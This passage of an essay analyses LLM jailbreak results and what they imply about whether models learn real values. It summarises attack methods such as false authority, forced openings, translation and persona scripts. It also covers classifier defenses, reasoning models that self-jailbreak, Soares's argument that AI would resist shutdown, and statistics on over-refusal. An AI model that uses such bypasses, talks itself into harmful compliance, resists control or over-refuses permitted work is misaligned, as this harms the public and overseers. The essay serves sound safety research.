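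GPT-5.6 Sol provides better evidence of how the trained model itself holds up. Nearly all plain requests about chemical weapons and explosives reached it, and it still had no universal jailbreaks in those areas. Its refusals may generalize well there, but output classifiers or reasoning monitors could also explain the result, since the table counts only what the provider blocked before the model began to answer.

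None of the plain requests reached Claude Fable 5, so its perfect record on them is no evidence of how good its safety training is.

A developer can measure how much protection classifiers add to a model's own defenses by running the same attacks with the classifiers on and off. Anthropic did this for its first Constitutional Classifiers, introduced in 2025. Jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time on the model without classifiers, according to the security vendor NeuralTrust (2026), and the system with classifiers blocked 95% of attempts, according to NeuronFeed. Anthropic wrote when it introduced the classifiers that it knew of no fully robust deep-learning model in production.

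The model stopped about 14% of these attempts by itself, and adding classifiers stopped another 81%. A system can therefore resist most jailbreaks even if its model resists few of them alone. We can't tell from these figures how much of the protection came from the model's training, because the classifiers might also have caught most of the attempts that the model refused. Comparable figures for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol don't seem to be public.

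*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the second version, which judges each answer together with the conversation that led to it. A classifier that takes little compute checks all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to one that takes more. The system also adds linear probes. Cunningham and colleagues report that in more than 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody got answers to all eight target questions as detailed as those of an undefended model. This result does not rule out partial successes.

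The probes make it harder to separate the filter from the model. If they read the model's own activations, they work only when the model represents the harm in some form. They could then catch jailbreaks that the model recognizes as harmful but doesn't refuse, without any change to the model itself. Classifiers are also trained networks, so they can miss attacks that their training didn't cover, such as the encoded requests that some filters have trouble with.

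External filters can also account for much of a system's over-refusal. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener and Brkić (2026) gave 19 models 141 biology research prompts of varying risk, and refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. They found that 99.8% of the strict refusals from Anthropic's service had the same policy code, which they attribute to how they accessed the models rather than to the models' weights. They also found that Claude Opus 4.7 was 65% worse than earlier versions at separating the risk levels and no better at detecting the riskiest prompts.

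Cunningham and colleagues report that their classifiers refuse only 0.05% of production traffic. But most users never ask about sensitive biology, so the refusal rate could be much higher for the few who do.

Comparisons between companies often mix the effects of safety training and filters. *Toward a safer future* (2026), Artificial Analysis' December safety index, tests closed models through their developers' services but runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. The test is realistic because attackers can do the same, but it can't show whose safety training is better. The setup can make a large difference. Attacks by CL Security Labs, a small group, never succeeded on one 405-billion-parameter model through a host's shared service, but they succeeded 26.6% of the time on a dedicated copy. The group attributes the failures on the shared service to the host's filter.

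### Unpatched or unable to generalize?

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, seems to have had little effective protection beyond its training. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested it for FAR.AI through DeepSeek's official service in May 2026. The model refused every direct request about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, but the three kinds of attack they then tried succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area.

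| Type of attack | Overall success | Attacker's time |
|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak that simulates a test mode | 100% | 15 minutes |
| False claim of authority | 99.6% | 45 minutes |
| Forced opening | 99.6% | 150 minutes |

The model also kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding while jailbroken, so the attacks didn't merely produce vague answers.

The public jailbreak, written for the earlier model DeepSeek-V3.2 and shared on social media, worked on V4-Pro without any changes. Timm and colleagues had rewritten public jailbreaks for their own tests because they expected providers to patch widely shared ones.

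V4-Pro's refusals generalize poorly in a basic sense, since it refuses plain requests but answers the same requests in a well-known disguise. But this doesn't show that broader safety training would fail. Under any of the three accounts, training against a jailbreak's exact text should stop it, so the public jailbreak probably survived because DeepSeek made little or no attempt to stop it. DeepSeek's models were also weak against jailbreaks in early 2025, when Fortune (2025) reported that R1 had failed to block any of 50 common jailbreak prompts in a test by Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania.

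Developers may also lack good ways to learn about such problems. Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, writes that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks, and that companies don't guarantee they will act on reports. Poor reporting routes are a weaker excuse when the jailbreak was already public.

In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (November 2026), Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine found that this Chinese model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% when they began its answer with the same short text for every request. Qi and colleagues had largely fixed this kind of weakness in Llama 2 with 256 recovery examples. Kimi's developer, Moonshot, may not have tried such training, or the training may not work as well on a much larger model.

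DeepSeek's weights are public, so other researchers could test the two explanations. They could fine-tune a copy of V4-Pro to refuse only the public jailbreak, then try the false claim of authority and the forced opening. If both still worked, that would be good evidence that the training generalizes poorly. If both became much weaker without a rise in over-refusal, DeepSeek's main failure would have been not trying to block jailbreaks. DeepSeek could use the result to improve its own service and later models, but it can't patch copies people have already downloaded.

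## Whether a jailbroken model lacks good values

DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every plain request about weapons, then answered nearly all of them when they were disguised. Perhaps the model never acquired the value its refusals seemed to express, or perhaps it did and the attacker tricked or overpowered it. The difference matters beyond jailbreaks because developers increasingly let models act for long periods with little supervision. A model that avoids harm only when a request looks familiar might do harm in an unfamiliar situation, even with no attacker present.

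### Right training, wrong goal

Researchers distinguish two ways training can produce an AI with the wrong aims. Training can reward the wrong thing (outer misalignment), or it can reward the right thing while the model learns a different objective that happens to produce the same behaviour in training (inner misalignment). If conditions then change, the model stays competent but pursues the wrong goal, which is called goal misgeneralization.

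Suppose developers reward a delivery robot for taking parcels to the right address, and every right address in training has a red door. The robot could learn to read addresses or to look for red doors, and either rule would earn full reward. On a new street where a different house has the red door, a robot that learned to look for red doors would still steer well and climb steps, but it would leave the parcel at the wrong house. A robot that fell over on unfamiliar paving would have a different problem, because its abilities would have failed.

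Jailbroken models often stay competent, as the definition requires, but it is less clear that they pursue a wrong goal. The robot seeks red doors without prompting, whereas a jailbroken model usually does what the user asked. A jailbreak can therefore show that a model learned something narrower than the intended rule, but it is weak evidence that the model has a hidden objective it would pursue on its own.

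### The argument from cheap tricks

*Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, a post from early 2026 on the forum LessWrong, makes the case that jailbroken models never learned the right rule. Its target is a view it attributes to Nora Belrose, Quintin Pope and Jan Leike, among others. They hold that human values appear throughout the training data and are natural concepts for a capable learner, so alignment should be fairly easy and get easier with scale. The argument against them has five steps:

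1. Some requests, such as one for a nerve agent recipe, are plainly harmful, and nobody training the model rewarded it for answering them.
2. The model can tell that these requests are harmful, even while jailbroken.
3. The rule against helping people cause serious harm is simple, common in the training data and heavily trained. If alignment by default works anywhere, it should work here.
4. Refusal still fails when someone translates the request, changes its tense, encodes it, puts it in a data file or asks the model to play a character.
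5. So the model probably understood the rule but learned narrow stand-ins for it, which produce refusals in training and fail elsewhere.

The post also rules out lack of effort as an explanation for the failures, because it assumes companies have strong commercial and legal reasons to stop jailbreaks. That assumption is fair for some companies but looks doubtful for DeepSeek, which apparently did little to stop a well-known public jailbreak.

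The first step is meant to rule out outer misalignment, but it is weaker than it looks. Nobody rewarded models for nerve agent recipes, but the same training did reward them for following instructions, and Wei and colleagues trace many jailbreaks to the conflict between following instructions and staying safe. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, written in 2026 at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that a truly aligned AI wouldn't get the best score in training, because it would sometimes disappoint the people grading it. Human raters may reward agreeableness more than sincerity, for example. If so, developers have partly trained models to give way to whoever is talking to them, and some jailbreaks result from rewarding the wrong thing.

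The third step depends on how simple the rule is. The rule takes only a sentence to state, but applying it means estimating what a stranger will do with an answer. The post avoids this difficulty by covering only blatant requests. But some of its easy tricks raise the difficulty again, because a question about how people made a weapon in the past could come from a historian.

### A different character

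One reply is that a jailbreak is a failure of the model but not of the assistant, which is only one of the many characters a language model can write as. Safety training shapes this helpful and harmless character. A commenter on the post argues that only a character has anything like preferences, so asking whether the whole model is aligned is like asking whether the human race is left-handed. On this view, a role-play script leaves the assistant's values intact and gets the model to write as another character. The commenter thinks that long lists of fake compliant answers, and requests that escalate over many turns, do the same more gradually.

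Andreoletti, defending the post, agreed that characters are closer to coherent agents than the model is, but said that what matters is whether the model as a whole is safe. On this framing, alignment by default predicts that developers can easily train an aligned character and that they can easily make it dominant, even against realistic attacks. Andreoletti considers jailbreaks strong evidence against the second prediction but weaker evidence against the first, because some jailbreaks work without any change of character. The commenter largely conceded the second point and hoped that research on keeping models in their default character would help.

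The reply has some support from outside the thread. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in one test when the scenario gave the AI a different name. But the reply is easy to overuse, because if every harmful answer counts as proof that the character changed, no observation could show that the assistant has bad values. A fair test needs a sign of the change that doesn't depend on the harmful answer. Researchers could ask a jailbroken model harmless questions about itself and its opinions, and see whether its answers differ from the assistant's usual ones. Translation attacks usually give no obvious reason to expect a difference.

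### A deceived assistant

Another reply is that the second step is mistaken, because the model may recognize that a kind of request is usually harmful but believe that this case is an exception. In a well-known early jailbreak, the user claimed that their late grandmother used to recite the recipe for napalm as a lullaby, and asked to hear it again. If the story were true, the user would already have heard the recipe many times, so repeating it would do little harm and might comfort them. A commenter concludes that the assistant is gullible but still has its values. In the commenter's view, the attacker's need to invent a good reason suggests that the model had absorbed a moral system the reason could appeal to.

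Other commenters disagreed about how widely this applies. One gave the example of the novel *Ender's Game*, in which a boy destroys an alien planet because adults have told him he is playing a simulation. Another answered that most jailbroken models instead resemble someone who is talked into committing murder while fully aware that it is wrong, and we would call that person unethical. This objection assumes that most jailbreaks don't rely on false beliefs, but the commenter was unsure how common the different kinds of jailbreak are.

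Measurements inside models support different sides for different attacks. The internal harm signal stayed strong under persona scripts but almost disappeared when the request looked like a coding task. "Knows the rule and breaks it" is probably a poor description of the coding case. This matters because the post uses that description to dismiss the simpler explanation that models aren't robust to hostile inputs.

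Researchers could test whether jailbreak stories work by giving a model good reasons to answer. They would give it pairs of stories matched in length, style and emotional tone, where answering would be right if the first story were true but wrong even if the second were. A deceived assistant with good values should answer the first far more often. If both worked equally well, stories like the one about the sad grandmother would be working through their style or by distracting the model.

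*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2026) describes a case that neither side explains easily. After harmless training on maths or code, reasoning models sometimes talked themselves into answering harmful requests. One of their strategies was to assume that the user had innocent intentions without being told so, and no attacker had lied to them. A defender of the reply could say that these models still looked for a justification, which a model with no relevant values wouldn't need. But a person who kept inventing innocent explanations for suspicious customers would seem more like someone willing to be fooled than someone who had been deceived.

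### Harmful inputs for any mind

The last reply is that a successful jailbreak doesn't show that a model has bad values. *Stop posting prompt injections on Twitter and calling it "misalignment"* classifies jailbreaks as misuse by clever users and points out that con artists and politicians regularly get people to act against their values. It also notes that nobody expects kitchenware to prevent every use its maker would dislike.

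The technical version of this reply for language models is that if enough search can make any model write anything, the existence of a harmful input doesn't distinguish good models from bad ones. A commenter on *Eliciting bad contexts*, which proposes searching a model's internals for inputs that cause bad behaviour, says that an attacker who controls the embedding of a single token can dictate about 124 tokens of output with a 50% success rate. Someone in the thread on LessWrong cited Wolf and colleagues' theorem for the same purpose. Another participant there replied that secure systems also have "adversarial inputs", such as the correct password, and that the aim is to make them too hard to find.

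The post's answer is that its examples take little effort to produce. Anyone who understands the rule would see that a nerve agent recipe is harmful in Zulu, in the past tense or inside a data file. A rough calculation shows why the effort matters. An observation multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of its probabilities under each. Suppose a model with narrow values would fail a certain test 95% of the time. If the test is gibberish found by a long search, a model with good values might fail 90% of the time, so a failure multiplies the odds of narrow values over good ones by only 1.06. If the test just moves the request into a data file, a model with good values might fail 20% of the time, so a failure multiplies those odds by almost five. The percentages are invented, but the contrast would remain even if they changed by fairly large amounts.

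The comparison with people is also less one-sided than the post suggests. An attacker can try thousands of times on a model that starts fresh each time, while a person remembers the last attempt and grows suspicious. simeon_c (2026), in *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that” Incident*, argues that no human comes close to current models' resistance to persistent and sophisticated attempts. Nobody has tested this on people, but models are probably worse than people at recognizing a harmful request when its format changes and better at withstanding months of pressure.

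The table shows how far each reply covers the main kinds of jailbreak.

| Jailbreak | Different character | Deceived assistant | Harmful inputs for any mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona script | Yes | If the script gives a justification | Weakly |
| Fake examples or gradual escalation | Yes, by drift | Sometimes | Partly, since people can also be led by steps |
| Sad story or false authority | No | Yes | Yes |
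| Forced opening | Arguably | No | No close human equivalent |
| Past-tense question | No | If the model infers an innocent purpose | No |
| Translation, cipher or image of text | No | No | No |
| Optimized gibberish | No | No | Yes |

The post's argument is strongest for changes of language and format, which none of the replies explains, but some of its examples are weak. The newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are now about as safe in Swahili as in widely used languages, and having to solve a cipher may itself distract the model. Requests printed in images are a better example, because GPT-4o answered many of these but mostly refused them after rewriting them as plain instructions.

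The post argues that even if developers eventually stop jailbreaks altogether, success after years of patching would be only weak evidence that alignment is easy. This is reasonable, since a model can learn a long list of exceptions without learning the rule behind them.

### Do capabilities generalize further than alignment?

The argument about jailbreaks continues an older one. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares predicted that AI systems would at some point become able to master fields far outside their training, and that their alignment would not carry over to those fields. He called this a "sharp left turn". His main analogy is evolution, which selected human ancestors for passing on their genes. Evolution gave them hunger and sexual desire, which served that end at the time. Once humans could reason about genes, they still didn't eat and have sex for the sake of reproduction,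 and they invented condoms to prevent it.

Soares's explanation is that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about thinking accurately, much as counting apples and counting sheep teach the same arithmetic. These different kinds of training therefore all push a learner towards general competence. But competence serves almost any goal, so nothing comparable pushes the learner towards the goal its developers intended. He also expects capable systems to have a reason to resist some constraints, because an AI can't achieve its goal if it is shut down.

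*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* explains the difference in terms of feedback. Suppose flawed training data teach a model that answers to logarithm problems usually begin with the digit 2. If the model relies on this habit to design a bridge, the bridge fails in simulation, and the model can track down the mistake. Now suppose flawed data teach it to value both kindness and making people dependent on it. The model may notice the second desire, but it will judge that desire by its current values, and it will get no feedback like the bridge failure to show that those values are wrong.

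Millidge, in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), argues the reverse, mainly because judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about, just as checking a proof is usually easier than finding one. Reward models, which judge answers during training, can be small additions to a much larger language model. Children know what they want long before they can get it, and adults rarely fail because they mistake a bad situation for a good one. The text that models learn from also contains a great deal about human values. And a system that is unsure whether something is good can assume it is bad, whereas acting well under uncertainty takes much more skill.

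In chat models, following that last piece of advice leads to over-refusal. But Millidge was writing about keeping a powerful AI from exploring unfamiliar values, where caution may be more valuable.

Jailbreaks provide some evidence for each side. Cipher attacks are a small example of capabilities generalizing further than refusal, and a difference in feedback helps explain why. If a model decodes a message wrongly, it gets nonsense and can try again, but if it decodes the message correctly and gives a harmful answer, nothing in the conversation indicates that the answer was wrong.

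But this falls well short of what Soares predicted. He is concerned about a far more capable system that has its own reasons to escape control. A chatbot that answers a cleverly worded question has shown no such reasons, and refusal has become more reliable in some of the most capable recent systems. Soares also said in advance that models getting better at moral questions wouldn't reassure him, so improvements in refusal before the sharp left turn would probably not change his mind either.

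The evidence supports Millidge's claim about judgement fairly well. Models often represent the harm in a request even as they answer it, and separate classifiers stop many attacks that get past a model's own refusals. Jailbreaks are stronger evidence against the further claim that good judgement leads to good behaviour, which he doesn't make. He writes that he doesn't fully understand how to instil values in a system whose behaviour is partly habit. He also concedes that reward models may have weak spots that a system could find by optimizing directly against them. Someone searching for a jailbreak is similarly looking for weak spots in a model's judgement of harm.

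*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of both positions, reconciles them partly by pointing to their different assumptions about supervision. This seems right for jailbreaks. Physical results correct a model's mistakes about bridges even if nobody is watching, but a person has to notice its mistakes about values. Developers provide that correction when they watch for jailbreaks and train against them, so a system running unattended would get much less of it.

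Anthropic researchers have given assessments that seem to conflict. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for the company's staff, evhub (2025) considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but is very worried about future ones. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both assessments can be true if models behave well in the situations people usually put them in and less predictably elsewhere.

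Lindsey's assessment is valuable because Anthropic's interpretability team can compare what the company trained with what the model learned, which outsiders can't do. It supports the idea that models learn narrow stand-ins for the intended values. But it comes from a statement of research priorities rather than a controlled test, and it concerns character in general more than jailbreaks. Lindsey also says "often", which allows for exceptions. In *Teaching Claude Why*, for example, training on ethical advice improved behaviour in situations very unlike the training.

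Broader generalization might also cause problems. simeon_c attributes an incident in which AI agents defied a colleague to guardrails against misuse, and compares their effect to trauma. In this view, a model trained to resist every attempt to extract dangerous help may become irrational about anything related. The comparison is speculative, though over-refusal is a milder version of the same problem. *Does the Friendliness of Current LLMs Depend on Poor Generalization?* suggests that resisting everything except a good argument may take roughly the ability needed to revise beliefs well in general. Research on resisting jailbreaks could then make models more capable in unfamiliar situations, and today's alignment methods might work less well on such models. The post poses this as a question for experiments and has no results yet.

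### Narrow values and outweighed values

Two pharmacists who normally refuse to sell drugs without a prescription might sometimes do so for different reasons. One believes in checking prescriptions but gives in when a customer argues for long enough. The other is only in the habit of checking them at the front counter, and sells people anything they ask for at the back door.

In a broad sense, every override is also a failure of generalization. Developers want a model to refuse even under pressure, and a model that gives in learned to put safety first in ordinary conversations but didn't extend that priority to harder ones. Someone could therefore object that the distinction is only verbal. But the broad sense also covers nearly every other mistake a trained system makes, so it is too loose to guide anyone choosing a remedy.

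A narrower and more substantive question is whether the value still affects the model's behaviour when the jailbreak succeeds. If it does, strengthening the value should help against many attacks at once, and the model should be fairly safe when nobody is attacking it. If it doesn't, developers have to extend the value to new situations, and the model could do harm in one of them even without an attacker.

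Researchers could test which pharmacist a jailbroken model resembles by putting requests of different severity into the same disguise and measuring how quickly the refusal rate rises with severity. The pharmacist who gives in to arguments should give up cough syrup sooner than morphine, because they still weigh the danger, while the one at the back door hands over both. The test doesn't require access to a model's internals, so it would work on commercial models too.

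The invented model that earlier separated weak connections from strong pressure gives an idea of the effect's size, assuming the harm signal rises with the severity of the request. The numbers are the same as before, and the disguise either raises the pressure to comply or weakens the link between the signal and refusal.

| Harm signal | Plain request refused | Disguised, value outweighed | Disguised, value too narrow |
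|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 93% | 12% | 46% |
| 5 | 99% | 50% | 50% |
| 7 | 99.9% | 88% | 54% |

Refusal of the disguised request rises by 76 percentage points across the three levels if pressure outweighed the value, but by only 8 points if the value was too narrow.

A real test should vary the scale of a single crime, such as defrauding one person or a whole town. Comparing weapons with petty fraud would mix severity with the amount of training, since developers probably train harder against weapons. The disguise also mustn't hide the severity, which researchers could check by asking the model to rate how serious the disguised request is without answering it. A model that rates the larger fraud as worse but answers both equally often would be much like the pharmacist at the back door.
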